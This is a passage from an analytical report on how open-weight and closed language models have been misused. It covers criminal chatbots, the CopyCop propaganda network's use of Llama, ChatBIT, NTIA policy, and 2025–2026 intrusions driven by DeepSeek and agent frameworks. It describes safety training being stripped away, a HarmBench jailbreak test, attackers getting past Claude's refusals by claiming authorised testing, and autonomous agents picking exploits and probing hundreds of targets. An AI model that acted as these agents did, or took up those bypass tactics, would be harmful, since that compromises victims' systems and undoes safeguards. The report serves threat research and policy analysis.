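| WolfGPT | July 2023 | Davinci-002 | Closed | Developer's API | $150 | None known |
| Evil-GPT | August 2023 | Davinci-003 | Closed | Developer's API | $10 | None known |
| BadGPT | August 2023 | GPT-3.5 | Closed | Probably developer's API | $120 a month | None known |
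| EscapeGPT | August 2023 | GPT-3.5 | Closed | Probably developer's API | $64.98 a month | None known |
| DarkBERT, DarkBARD, BLACKHATGPT | August 2023 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | $80 to $199 a month | None known |
| DarkGPT | By October 2023 | Davinci-003 | Closed | Probably developer's API | $0.78 for 50 messages | None known |
| FreedomGPT | By October 2023 | Luna AI Llama2 Uncensored | Open | Probably own copy | $10 for 100 messages | None known |
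| WormGPT (xzin0vich) | October 2024 | Mixtral | Open | Unknown | Subscription or single payment | None known |
| Xanthorox | October 2024 | Gemini and other commercial products | Closed | Developer's API, at least for Gemini | $300 a month | None known |
| WormGPT (keanu) | February 2025 | Grok | Closed | Developer's API | Not published | None known |
| Nytheon AI | By June 2025 | Llama, Gemma 3, Qwen2, Reka Flash 3 | Open | Own copies | Not published | None known |
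| KawaiiGPT | July 2025 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Free | None known |
| WormGPT 4 | September 2025 | Undisclosed | Unknown | Unknown | $50 a month | None known |

Of the 18 products, 12 have a known or reported model, and four of those 12 used open weights. Open releases therefore supplied part of this trade, but the products don't show that open weights gave criminals something they would otherwise have lacked. A buyer who wanted FreedomGPT in autumn 2023 could have chosen a service built on an OpenAI model instead, and several of those worked better. The lack of known victims is less informative, since phishing emails are as hard to trace to these chatbots as to LLaMA.

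Three of the 2023 products ended when OpenAI retired what they ran on, and Google closed Xanthorox's accounts, but no company can cut off Nytheon AI in these ways because it uses open weights. Open weights may therefore matter more for keeping a criminal service running than for how well it works.

The evidence better supports the claim that criminal chatbots are mostly rebranded access to ordinary models. No seller is known to have trained a model from scratch, and eight of the 12 products ran on closed models from OpenAI, Google or xAI. But six products remain unidentified, and the table covers only services that researchers happened to examine. A security executive told The Record that there were hundreds more, including some built on DeepSeek.

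Free access to open models is also a reason to expect few of them among products for sale. Cisco Talos' *Cybercriminal abuse of large language models* notes that anyone can download an uncensored version of Llama 2 and run it at home with Ollama, a free program. A criminal who can do that does not need to pay a seller $90 a month. Products for sale therefore mostly show what less skilled buyers use, and give little indication of how many offenders run their own copies.

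Almost everyone who investigates these products sells protection against them. Simonovich recommends Cato's products by name in his reports, Sancho and colleagues mention a Trend Micro filter for jailbreaks, and Unit 42 advertises a security assessment in the article where it calls the tools "a new baseline for digital risk". Unit 42 also says its analysis confirms that attackers are actively using the tools, but its evidence consists of advertisements, user counts and its own tests. The findings about underlying models, such as Sancho and colleagues' report that a notorious criminal AI is Gemini with a flirtatious personality, deserve more trust. They make the products less frightening, which does not help a security company commercially.

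Sancho and colleagues think that sellers stick with closed models because locally run ones can't match them on quality and cost. That reason has weakened as open models have caught up, but demand for closed models remains. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, find that offenders on forums mostly adopt mainstream products. The May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes hackers, some linked to China, who register accounts automatically and pool their access to Gemini, Claude and OpenAI's models so that bans disrupt them less.

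## The licensed Llama releases, state use and propaganda, 2023 to 2025

Many criminal chatbots run on closed models, but governments have stronger reasons than criminals to want their own copy of a model. A propagandist who uses ChatGPT leaves every prompt on an American company's computers, and a military laboratory has even more to hide. From July 2023, anyone who accepted Meta's terms could download Llama 2, and later Llama 3 and 3.1, which gave both an alternative. Two of the best-documented cases of state-linked use involve Meta's models. CopyCop is a Russian network of fake news sites, and ChatBIT is a chatbot from researchers linked to China's military.

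### What Meta's licence could enforce

With Llama 2, Meta began setting rules for what people could do with its weights instead of trying to choose who received them. A service with more than 700 million users needs a separate licence. According to the Reuters investigation *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024), the terms also ban use for "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage", developing weapons and inciting violence. GZERO Media notes that some open-source advocates don't consider Llama truly open source because of these rules.

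Meta also published a Responsible Use Guide, which advises developers to imagine how people might abuse their product, try the abuse themselves before launch and give users a way to report problems. New America's *Responsible Use* (2023) found that the guide lacked specifics and observed that Meta was placing "a huge amount of trust" in these developers. The advice is sensible for a company that builds a college-admissions chatbot, but it does nothing to stop a user who downloads the model to abuse it.

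The 700-million-user rule is fairly easy to enforce because few companies are that large and all have legal staff. The ban on espionage is much harder to enforce, because Meta would have to discover the violation, identify the violator, and sue in a court whose rulings the violator obeys, and a foreign intelligence service will not appear in court. Cheung (2024), in *PRC Adapts Meta’s Llama for Military and Security AI Applications*, calls such restrictions "paper tigers".

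Meta had also trained the chat versions of Llama 2 to decline harmful requests, but this training was not much of an obstacle either. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a US government review, cites an experiment in which researchers removed the safety training from the 13-billion-parameter version for less than $200 while preserving the model's performance.

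Meta announced in March 2025 that people had downloaded Llama models more than a billion times. The figure gives an idea of how many copies Meta would have to track, but it isn't a count of users, because one developer can download many versions, or the same one repeatedly.

The small models also got much better. NTIA notes that the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, released in April 2024, outperformed the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on several benchmarks. An 8-billion-parameter model runs on a single gaming graphics card, so a propaganda operation no longer needed a data centre to produce passable articles on its own equipment.

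### CopyCop's move from closed models to Llama

CopyCop, also known as Storm-1516, runs websites that pose as local newspapers, political parties and fact-checkers. *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025), a report by the American security company Recorded Future, attributes the sites to John Mark Dougan, a US citizen living in Moscow. He has support from the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, a Moscow organisation, and from the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. The network uses a language model to rewrite real news articles, often with a pro-Russian slant, so that the sites look like working newsrooms. It publishes fabricated stories among these articles, and friendly influencers share the fabricated stories on social media.

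The network first used closed models. Researchers at Clemson University found that DCWeekly, an early site in the network, had used an OpenAI model to rewrite articles in 2023. In October 2024 the Washington Post reported that the GRU began paying for Dougan's own AI server after his sites had trouble accessing Western AI systems. Dougan told a Moscow roundtable in January 2025 that there were no very good models "to amplify Russian news" and that Russians needed to train some without Western bias.

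CopyCop is therefore a rare documented case of displacement, in which an operator had trouble with closed services and switched to an open model. The controls on closed models had some effect, since the GRU had to pay for a server, but open weights let the operation continue on a system that no AI company could shut down.

The evidence that CopyCop uses Llama is good, though mostly circumstantial. At the roundtable, Dougan mentioned an "uncensored" version of Llama. A French television interview in June 2025 showed a script on his screen that calls Ollama, a free program for running models on one's own computer. In March 2025, a login page for Open WebUI, a chat interface often used with private models, appeared on a domain linked to him. An article on one of the fake American sites also mistakenly included model output giving a knowledge cutoff of January 2023, close to the March 2023 cutoff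 of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.

Recorded Future names two altered copies, dolphin-2.9-llama3-8b and Llama-3-8B-Lexi-Uncensored, as the likely candidates. This is closer to an educated guess, because the company chose them mainly because they were the most popular uncensored versions. It also describes them in one passage as versions of Llama 3.1, although their names indicate Llama 3. These doubts don't affect the more important finding that Dougan was very likely running an altered Llama model on his own server.

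The switch may have made the articles worse. Silver City News, one of the fake American papers, ended an "exclusive" on Russian military plans with a note that "this rewrite aims to provide a clear and concise summary". Recorded Future suggests that removing a model's refusals can also damage its ability to follow instructions, which may explain why CopyCop keeps publishing such notes. But the network made similar mistakes in 2024, when Recorded Future (2024) found text from a language model in its headlines, so careless editing is probably part of the explanation.

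### How many people CopyCop reached

Recorded Future identified at least 200 new CopyCop sites between January and September 2025. At least 141 posed as French outlets and 35 as American ones, and others targeted Canada and Armenia or published in Turkish, Ukrainian and Swahili. Including 94 German sites the company had reported earlier, the year's total was about 300. This total is weak evidence of what Llama contributed, because registering a website doesn't require a language model. In May 2024 the network had registered 120 sites in three days.

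The number of readers is unknown, but many of the sites probably had very few. Of the 35 American sites, 29 had never carried an original CopyCop story or been mentioned on social media. They only republished rewritten news. In June 2024, Recorded Future had likewise found "little to no amplification" of the network's new AI-generated content.

The fabricated stories spread much further. In one, a deepfake video showed a 16-year-old accusing Armenia's prime minister, Nikol Pashinyan, of sexual abuse. Recorded Future rates the spread of such stories on the Breakout Scale, which runs from one to six. CopyCop's narratives routinely reach category three, meaning they spread across several social media platforms, or category four, meaning mainstream media pick them up. Some earlier ones reached category five, meaning celebrities or other prominent people repeated the claim. The scale doesn't measure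 whether a story changes anyone's mind or vote.

These successes are not good evidence of harm from Llama. The Center for Geopolitical Expertise probably prepared most of the fabricated stories, in some cases with Dougan, and a text model can't produce a deepfake video. Llama mainly supplied the filler articles around the stories and videos. The filler may make a fake newspaper more convincing to a reader who looks around the site, but nobody has measured this. It may also influence AI systems, as Dougan has said he wants, if they pick up the articles from search results or training data.

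Recorded Future calls CopyCop's impact "significant" and recommends its own products for tracking it, but in the same report it lists the private language models among changes that brought "only marginal improvements" to the network's reach, resilience and credibility. The second judgement is more useful here because it concerns the models specifically. It also fits Narayanan and Kapoor's 2023 argument that the cost of writing lies does not limit disinformation campaigns.

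The model was very likely Llama 3, and Dougan ran his own copy of it. There is plenty of confirmed output, but no confirmed harm that depended on Llama.

### ChatBIT

On 1 November 2024, Pomfret and Pang reported that six Chinese researchers had adapted a Llama model into ChatBIT, a tool for gathering and processing military intelligence and answering military questions. Some of the six worked at institutes of the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of the People's Liberation Army (PLA).

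Pomfret and Pang say ChatBIT was built on Llama 2 13B, which they say was released in February 2023, but Llama 2 came out in July. Cheung, an analyst at the Jamestown Foundation, an American think tank, cites the Chinese paper directly. He sometimes mentions Llama 2, but he traces ChatBIT to the 13-billion-parameter model in Meta's February 2023 paper, which was trained on one trillion word fragments, half as many as Llama 2. The Decoder's *Chinese military adapts Meta's AI model despite licensing restrictions* also names Llama-13B as the base model. ChatBIT therefore probably descends from the original LLaMA, which leaked, rather than from a model Meta released to the public. The researchers retrained the model, so they must have had its weights, but how they got them is unknown.

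Reports overstated ChatBIT's quality. Reuters wrote that it outperformed some models that were roughly 90% as capable as GPT-4. Cheung shows that the comparison was with Vicuna-13B, another chatbot based on LLaMA, and that the 90% figure came from Vicuna's makers. They had claimed 90% of the quality of ChatGPT, with GPT-4 as the judge. ChatBIT beat Vicuna on BLEU and ROUGE, two scores that measure how many words and phrases an answer shares with a reference answer. It also correctly answered a question about the US Army Research Laboratory that Vicuna got wrong. But ChatBIT had trained on military dialogues and Vicuna was a general chatbot, so this was an easy comparison for ChatBIT to win.

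Joelle Pineau, a vice president of AI research at Meta, dismissed ChatBIT's 100,000 military dialogues as "a drop in the ocean" next to the trillions of word fragments that most models train on. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because adapting an existing model takes far less data than building one from scratch. Stanford had turned LLaMA into Alpaca with 52,000 examples. Her doubt about what ChatBIT's researchers had achieved is still reasonable, because their tests were weak.

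There is no evidence that anyone used ChatBIT in a military operation. The researchers did not say whether it was in service, and they described strategic planning and command decisions as things to explore in future. Cheung nevertheless concludes that Chinese adaptations of Llama "are improving the country's national defense capabilities". His other examples don't establish this either:

- Researchers at the Aviation Industry Corporation of China, a state-owned defence company, used Llama 2 to plan radar jamming. Their system scored about 25% to 31% better in a simulation.
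- Researchers at NORINCO, an arms manufacturer under US sanctions, explored Llama 2 for controlling simulated troops in training exercises.
- Police researchers studied Llama for summarising reports and setting priorities, including in the city of Yueqing.

These are research projects, though some may have led to undisclosed working systems. Recorded Future's *Artificial Eyes* finds that the PLA and China's defence industry have likely bought generative AI for intelligence work. Such purchases are closer to deployment, but they don't show that the buyers use Llama.

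Meta told Reuters that any PLA use of its models was "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy", but did not say how it could stop such use. Three days later, Meta announced that it would make Llama available to US national security agencies and their contractors, including Lockheed Martin and Palantir. The general ban stayed in place, with an exception for the United States and some allies. The following July, a Singaporean school of international studies still described enforcing the Llama 3 ban as a challenge (RSIS, 2025).

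The exception makes it harder to treat military use as misuse in itself. Meta's terms prohibit a chatbot that summarises intelligence for the PLA but allow a similar one for the Pentagon, and neither necessarily harms anyone. ChatBIT is better described as a licence violation with military potential. China's access to American models also soon mattered less, because DeepSeek released R1 within three months of the Reuters report.

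### The NTIA's decision to wait

The US government had considered the risk of foreign military use before ChatBIT made the news. In October 2023, President Biden ordered a review of models with widely available weights. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, received 332 public comments and published the review in July 2024. The NTIA looked for marginal risk and found clear evidence of it in only one area.

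| Risk | Evidence in the NTIA report | Judgement on marginal risk |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | No current model helped more than the internet did | Unclear |
| Cyberattacks | Llama 2 may have helped attackers obtain login details | Unclear; perhaps greatest for phishing |
| Military use by rival states | Some foreign actors were already experimenting | Unknown |
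| Sexual images of children and of non-consenting adults | Documented increases after open image models appeared | Higher |
| Political deepfakes | People had made them with both open and closed models | Possibly not substantial |
| Disinformation | People were already using open models for it | Experts disagreed |

The evidence in the cyberattack case is weaker than the NTIA's wording suggests. The main text says Llama 2 "may have helped" attackers, while an endnote says it "has already helped" them. Both rely on a news story about findings by the security company CrowdStrike. CRN's *5 Big Things To Know From CrowdStrike’s 2024 Threat Report* (2024) reports that CrowdStrike had "rarely observed" generative AI in attacks during 2023, and that its senior vice president Adam Meyers described scripts whose comments resembled those that language models write. This resemblance is weak evidence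 of which model an attacker used, and it can't show whether the attacker ran their own copy.

The review also left out smaller models. Biden's order covered models with at least tens of billions of parameters, and the NTIA treated anything under 10 billion as outside its remit. This excluded most of the image models behind the one clear finding, as well as the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 that CopyCop probably used. The NTIA acknowledged the problem and used Llama 3 as an example of why a size threshold goes out of date.

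The NTIA considered restricting open weights, monitoring them, or actively promoting them. It chose monitoring because it judged that the evidence neither justified restrictions nor ruled them out permanently. The government would collect evidence, compare it with thresholds set in advance, and act if a model crossed one. In an example from an appendix, the government should consider restricting either the models or the materials if someone with a specialised master's degree could use a model to build a weapon from materials that are legal to buy from a specialist supplier.

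### Objections to monitoring

Supporters of open models mostly welcomed the report. Mozilla's *NTIA Affirms the Importance of Openness in AI* (2024) praised the decision not to restrict them, and Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy & Technology, quoted by MeriTalk, agreed that there was not yet enough evidence of novel risks. In comments to the NTIA, the software company Databricks had gone further, arguing that developers should be free to publish even the most advanced models. Some commenters thought the First Amendment might protect publishing weights. The NTIA conceded that monitoring also has drawbacks, because compulsory disclosures could expose trade secrets and would burden small companies most.

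The argument for acting sooner is that waiting for evidence is risky when nobody can undo a release. The NTIA acknowledged that evidence strong enough to justify restrictions might appear only after a dangerous model was already public. It proposed monitoring closed models as an early warning, because open models tend to catch up with them after a delay it called the "policymaking runway". Commenters estimated this delay at about six months to a year and a half, which is not long for a government to notice a danger, agree on a rule and defend it in court.

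This early-warning system is reasonable for capabilities, since the government can test a closed model for weapons knowledge before an open one catches up. It works much less well for misuse of private copies, as CopyCop shows. Much of the evidence that CopyCop used Llama came from Dougan's public remarks, a television interview and his publishing mistakes, so a more careful operator would have left far less evidence.

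Restrictions also had a serious weakness, because developers in other countries could keep releasing models. This objection became much stronger in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1.

### What became of the monitoring

The NTIA wrote that the government did not yet have the capacity to monitor many of these risks, and political support for building that capacity soon disappeared. President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, less than six months after the report came out. His AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged open-weight models, a policy close to the third option the NTIA had considered and rejected.

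Some of the work continued under the Action Plan, which assigned the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the renamed US AI Safety Institute, to evaluate advanced models for national security risks. In September 2025 the centre published a comparison of DeepSeek's models with American ones, the sort of capability tracking the NTIA had wanted. But no US agency is known to have published the risk indicators and thresholds central to the NTIA's plan, or to keep a regular public count of how people misuse open models. Since 2024, when the evidence was too thin for a decision, new evidence has come mainly from security companies, journalists and academics.

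## DeepSeek-R1 and cyberattacks that ran on open-weight models

The Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of R1 on 20 January 2025, the day President Trump revoked the order behind the NTIA's review. R1 came closer to the best closed models at maths and programming than any earlier open release. By mid-2026, security companies were publishing logs of intrusions that ran partly on DeepSeek's models. These cases are better evidence of harm than the criminal chatbots because several involve a named model and confirmed victims. But in the two cases with the clearest record of how the attackers accessed the model, they used an online service and did not need to download the weights.

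### What set R1 apart

R1 is a reasoning model, which writes out its reasoning at length before it answers. OpenAI had introduced the approach in September 2024 with o1, but kept the weights private and hid most of the reasoning. DeepSeek published R1's weights and a paper on its training, which relied heavily on rewarding the model for correct answers to problems that a computer could check. A reasoning model is more useful to an attacker than one that only writes fluently, because breaking into a network takes many steps, and the model has to notice when a step fails and try something else.

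DeepSeek also chose a looser licence than Meta's, the MIT licence, which permits nearly any use. The price probably mattered more, since Meta's bans on certain uses were hard to enforce anyway. DeepSeek charged about 95% less for API access than OpenAI or Anthropic did for comparable models, according to *DeepSeek Is a Win for Chinese Hackers* (Uren, 2025).

The full R1 is hard to run at home, which makes a cheap online service attractive. Its 671 billion parameters take up about 670 gigabytes at one byte each, roughly 28 times the memory of a 24-gigabyte gaming graphics card. DeepSeek also released six smaller models, made by training versions of Qwen and Llama on R1's answers. A laptop can run the smallest of these, but they are much weaker than the full R1. A hacker who wanted the full model could rent a server with several data-centre chips, or open an account with DeepSeek and pay a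 few dollars.

Governments reacted mainly to a different danger, the risk to users' data. Italy banned DeepSeek from operating in the country and Australia banned it from government devices, in part because Chinese law requires companies to help with the state's intelligence work. People who run the model on their own machines avoid this risk.

Uren considered hackers the more realistic problem. Google had just reported that more than 20 China-backed groups were using Gemini for tasks such as researching targets, writing scripts and translating. He expected a capable Chinese model to make their work easier, though not to be a "game changer", and he expected Google's investigators to lose sight of groups that switched to it.

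Google would be unable to monitor a group that moved to DeepSeek's website, even if DeepSeek had never published a model. DeepSeek holds its service's logs, but unlike OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, it is not known to publish regular reports on misuse. Outsiders are less likely to hear about misuse of DeepSeek's service than about misuse of ChatGPT.

### Weak refusals, fake downloads and criminal use

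Early press coverage of DeepSeek's security risks often conflated tests of the model's refusals, malware that used DeepSeek's name, and criminals' actual use of the model.

In the best-known test, the networking company Cisco gave R1 50 harmful requests from a standard set called HarmBench and found that it refused none. Cisco reported that the same attacks succeeded 26% of the time against OpenAI's o1-preview and 96% of the time against Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model. R1 was therefore about as easy to misuse as the leading open model already available. The result matters more for DeepSeek's online service than for the downloadable model, because anyone with the weights can train the refusals away.

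The fake downloads harmed people, but they relied on DeepSeek's fame and had little to do with R1's capabilities. In late January 2025 someone uploaded two packages with names resembling DeepSeek's to PyPI, a public library of Python code. The security company Positive Technologies found that they stole credentials from developers who installed them. Kaspersky, another security company, later described a fake R1 installer that criminals promoted through search advertisements. Criminals have used other popular products as bait in the same way, and could easily have used R1's name if the model had been closed.

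In *CPR Finds Threat Actors Already Leveraging DeepSeek and Qwen*, the Israeli security company Check Point reported that soon after the models came out, it saw criminals sharing jailbreak prompts for DeepSeek, discussing how to use it to get past banks' fraud checks, and using Qwen to develop programs that steal personal information. Others were using ChatGPT, Qwen and DeepSeek together to fix scripts for sending spam.

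Check Point says it saw criminals "quickly shifting" from ChatGPT to the new models, but it gives no counts and names no victims, and the spammers in its example still used ChatGPT. The jailbreak prompts suggest that these criminals were mostly using a hosted service, since someone with their own copy could use a version with the refusals removed. Check Point expected such versions of DeepSeek and Qwen to appear, which implies that the misuse it had seen did not depend on them. The report is therefore decent evidence that offenders were interested in DeepSeek within weeks, but it does little to show that the open release gave them anything the website didn't.

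### Malware that consults a model while it runs

In 2025 researchers found two programs that each sent requests to an open-weight model while running, then executed the commands or code it returned. Normally, a programmer who asks a model for malicious code no longer needs the model once the code is written.

In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, described malware called LameHug. Attackers had sent it from a compromised email account to Ukrainian government bodies, in messages that appeared to come from a ministry official. Once opened, LameHug sent prewritten instructions to Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a programming model from Alibaba, and received commands for collecting information about the computer and copying documents. CERT-UA attributed LameHug with moderate confidence to APT28, a hacking group that Western governments link to the GRU. Google Threat Intelligence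 Group, which calls it PROMPTSTEAL, later described it as the first malware it had observed querying a language model in live operations.

The LameHug malware used Qwen through Hugging Face, a third-party host that could cancel the attackers' access. The attackers seem to have planned for this, since the security company SentinelOne found 284 separate access keys in the malware. Running Qwen on a private server would have prevented Hugging Face from cutting them off, but it would also have given investigators an address to trace.

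It is hard to see what the model added. For decades, spies have used prewritten commands to collect system information and documents. Newly generated commands may be harder for antivirus software to recognise. But LameHug carried its instructions in readable form and had to contact a well-known website to get answers, and defenders can look for both. CERT-UA did not say whether the attackers obtained any files.

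PromptLock attracted more attention, but it turned out not to be an attack. The Slovak security company ESET announced it in August 2025 as the first known ransomware powered by AI. It used OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released three weeks earlier, to write scripts that searched a computer's files, copied them and encrypted them. It accessed the model through Ollama, so no AI company would see the requests.

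ESET found PromptLock on VirusTotal and noted that it looked like a proof of concept. Researchers at New York University then identified it as the prototype from their study, *Ransomware 3.0*, and said they had uploaded it during testing. Nobody used it against a real victim. The researchers estimated that one complete attack used about 23,000 tokens, which would cost around 70 cents through a commercial service and nothing in fees with an open model. That saving is too small to give a ransomware gang a reason to switch, but PromptLock shows that a 20-billion-parameter open model was good enough to write such scripts.

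### One operator and more than 460 targets

The most detailed account of an attacker using DeepSeek comes from Unit 42. *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits* (Poireault, 2026) covered Unit 42's findings on 31 July 2026. The operator was a Chinese-speaking, self-described security researcher in Zhuhai. They ran DeepSeek through Hermes, a free agent framework from the American company Nous Research. An agent framework is software that lets a model use tools, such as a search engine or a command line, and returns the results so the model can decide on its next step. The operator gave orders through Telegram.

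Unit 42 recovered the log of one session from 7 May 2026. It found no instructions from the operator after the initial task, so the agent appears to have made the remaining decisions itself:

1. It chose a known flaw in Langflow, a program for building AI tools, downloaded attack code that somebody else had published, and found 84 installations to check. One had a vulnerable version, but its settings blocked the attack.
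2. It gave up on Langflow, compared how widely organisations used ten families of products, and looked for popular attack code from 2026. It settled on n8n, a program for automating office work, partly because the code had 258 stars on GitHub.
3. It found 25,209 n8n installations in China, sampled about 100 and probed roughly 40. Three had vulnerable versions.
4. It then reread the attack code and realised that it needed a form open to the public. The forms it had found required a login. It scanned more than 50 further targets without finding a suitable one, and the log ends there.

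None of the automated attacks succeeded, but the operator took data from three organisations and ran commands on 11 systems by working manually, using ordinary scanning scripts and known flaws in other products. The operator also targeted a Malaysian government body for several days. Unit 42 counted more than 460 attempted targets across the automated and manual work. There may have been more, because the operator had deleted a file that listed targets.

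Unit 42 says the agent did "hundreds of hours of manual targeting analysis in mere minutes". That is hard to believe, because the agent spent the session checking version numbers on a few dozen servers, and hackers already have scripts for that. Unit 42 also calls the margin of failure narrow, since targets with weaker settings would have been compromised. That is true, but the agent picked a flaw by its popularity and only later noticed a condition that ruled out nearly every target. A skilled human would probably have read the code first. More impressively, the log shows that the agent recovered from a dead end and chose a new target without help, which the criminal chatbots of 2023 could not do.

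#### Whose service the operator used

Unit 42 found that the agent sent its requests to DeepSeek's own API, where the company could have banned the account. The operator did not download the model's weights and could have done the same thing if DeepSeek had never published them, so the case is almost no evidence about the effect of publishing weights.

The operator had also set up programming agents from two closed providers, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, and connected to both through an intermediary. OpenAI told Unit 42 that its safeguards had refused requests that broke its rules and that, before Unit 42 contacted it, it had disabled an account it believes belonged to this campaign. The surviving Claude Code sessions contain only connection tests and similar housekeeping.

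Unit 42 infers that these controls probably pushed the operator towards DeepSeek as the most permissive choice. This is plausible, but the operator may simply have chosen DeepSeek because it was cheap and easy to reach from China, where neither OpenAI nor Anthropic offers its services. The operator had also configured Qwen and three other Chinese models, which fits this explanation.

The operator had given OpenAI's Codex full access to the folders that held the attack code, and Unit 42 calls the overlap between those folders and the successful attacks "notable". Unit 42 recovered no Codex conversations, so it is not publicly known whether Codex helped with the manual work before the ban. If it did, a closed model contributed to the only attacks that worked.

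Unit 42 discovered the operation through a file server that the agent had opened when asked over Telegram to share files. The server exposed the operator's entire home folder, including the access keys, target lists and logs. The operator had otherwise been careful, emptying folders of attack code after use and turning off Codex's local records.

### Intrusions with confirmed victims

Other attackers had more success with DeepSeek in 2026. The security company Hunt.io found 13 servers in Hong Kong that held stolen source code, attack scripts and the attackers' logs. SC Media's *Chinese actors leverage AI tools for automated cyberattacks* (2026) reports that the attackers used Claude Code and DeepSeek-v4-pro to rework attack code, think through ways around defences and write phishing pages. They stole employee data from a Thai government system and broke into the Afghan government's citizen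 complaint system. They also attacked companies in Taiwan and stole administrator logins through a payment platform.

In this case the model is named and the harm is confirmed, but it is unclear how the attackers accessed DeepSeek and how much of the work a closed model did. The program Claude Code normally runs on Anthropic's models, but users can connect it to other companies' models, including DeepSeek's, so its presence does not prove that Claude took part.

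In July, Hunt.io found a second Thai case, which is easy to mistake for another DeepSeek intrusion. *Thailand's Ministry of Finance Targeted With Hermes AI Agent Running Unattended* (2026), by Hunt.io and the security researcher Bob Diachenko, describes 585 files that attackers left exposed while an intrusion at the ministry was still under way. The attackers had set the Hermes agent to act without asking for approval. According to its logs, it looked for ways to gain higher privileges and listed a folder with personnel records going back to 2012.

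The attackers had compromised several of the ministry's systems, but Hunt.io and Diachenko found no evidence that data had left the network. The Record's *Hackers used autonomous AI agent to spy on Thailand's finance ministry* reports that the ministry had not acknowledged the breach and did not answer questions. Hermes is a framework that can run on many models, open or closed, and Hunt.io and Diachenko do not identify the model the attackers used, so the case can't yet be counted as an attack that ran on an open-weight model.

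#### Vapor Panda and ARTEX

The largest campaign began on 17 October 2026 and targeted more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries over 11 days. CrowdStrike attributes it to Vapor Panda, a group it links to China. The group used ARTEX, a free framework that coordinates several agents at once. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) identifies the models used as DeepSeek and "another commercial LLM".

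The Hacker News' *Chinese Hackers Use AI-Powered ARTEX to Target Over 200 Organizations Worldwide* (2026) reports that CrowdStrike confirmed activity after a successful break-in at nine organisations. That is under 5% of the more than 200 targets, although the true figure could be higher. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026) reports that the group carried out extensive intrusions at the foreign ministries of two Latin American countries, probably entered a third, and compromised an interior ministry in the Middle East. These findings are CrowdStrike's, and neither its report nor the press coverage that Bot Mutiny reviewed cites confirmation from a government or a victim.

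*ARTEX at Scale* (Trent, 2026) describes one human operator directing a hierarchy of agents that shared what they had learned, changed course when blocked, and avoided computers with security monitoring. In one intrusion, the agents read about 1.4 billion tokens for planning alone. At a hypothetical price of 30 cents per million tokens, that would cost $420, a trivial amount for a spy agency. CrowdStrike's wording suggests that the group paid for DeepSeek as an online service, but doesn't confirm it.

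ARTEX's author had withdrawn it on 8 October, nine days before this campaign started. Modified copies and a paid edition stayed in use, according to an FBI alert described in YAC News' *ARTEX AI hacking tool copies still circulate, FBI alert says* (2026). Frameworks are therefore as hard to recall as model weights, and restricting open models would not have kept ARTEX from hackers.

ARTEX also appears in cases that are not known to involve open models. Attackers used it to steal data in a campaign against South Korean financial institutions, according to CrowdStrike's *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026). *China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems* (Constantin, 6 December 2026) relayed a New York Times report that officials had tied ARTEX to breaches at both agencies. If the officials are right, these are among the most serious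 intrusions yet to involve AI agents. But knowing that attackers used ARTEX is not enough to identify the model, since Vapor Panda alone ran it on two.

#### Mixed and private set-ups

Some attackers use open and closed models interchangeably. CrowdStrike examined four hacking groups active between May and August 2026 and found that they mostly used versions of Claude, along with DeepSeek's models, according to Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says Four Hacking Groups Used Claude and DeepSeek Models* (2026). They often got past refusals by claiming to be running authorised security tests. One group compromised at least 15 organisations in a campaign against Argentine health care. Because the four groups mostly used Claude, a closed model, it would be wrong to attribute these compromises to open-weight models.

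The closest example of attackers running private copies is the North Korean group Kimsuky. The South Korean security company Genians found that the group had built three set-ups for running models on its own machines, using Ollama, GPT4All and Msty. These let the hackers ask questions about their own collected documents without sending anything to an outside company, according to The Block's *North Korea's Kimsuky integrates AI into cyberattacks targeting crypto and finance* (2026). Genians linked the work to writing malware, analysing data and automating attacks. Only open weights allow this sort of use, but no known theft or break-in has been traced to these models.

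| Case | Date | Model | Access route | Confirmed result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LameHug | July 2025 | Qwen2.5-Coder | Third-party host | Emails reached Ukrainian government bodies; no confirmed theft |
| PromptLock | August 2025 | gpt-oss-20b | Own copy | None; academic prototype |
| Operator in Zhuhai | May 2026 | DeepSeek | Developer's API | None from automated attacks; manual work took data from three organisations and ran commands on 11 systems |
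| Hong Kong servers | June 2026 | DeepSeek-v4-pro, with Claude Code | Unclear | Thai employee data stolen; Afghan government system breached |
| Thai finance ministry | June to July 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Several systems compromised; no sign of stolen data |
| CrowdStrike's four groups | May to August 2026 | Mostly Claude, some DeepSeek | Unclear for DeepSeek | At least 15 organisations compromised by one group |
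| Kimsuky | Reported August 2026 | Unidentified local models | Own copies | None traced to the models |
| Vapor Panda | October 2026 | DeepSeek and another commercial model | Unclear | Break-ins confirmed at nine organisations |

Most of the 2026 cases came to light because the attackers left a server open to the internet. This applies to the operator in Zhuhai, both of Hunt.io's discoveries, all four of CrowdStrike's groups and Vapor Panda. Misuse of a private copy of a model is usually harder to detect than misuse through an API, but that matters less for these discoveries, because a careless hacker is about as likely to expose a server in either case. None of the exposed servers is known to have revealed a private copy of DeepSeek, which is some evidence that most hackers of this kind still preferred paid services in 2026. However, hackers who run their own model may also be more careful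 to secure their servers.

### Skill, speed and old flaws

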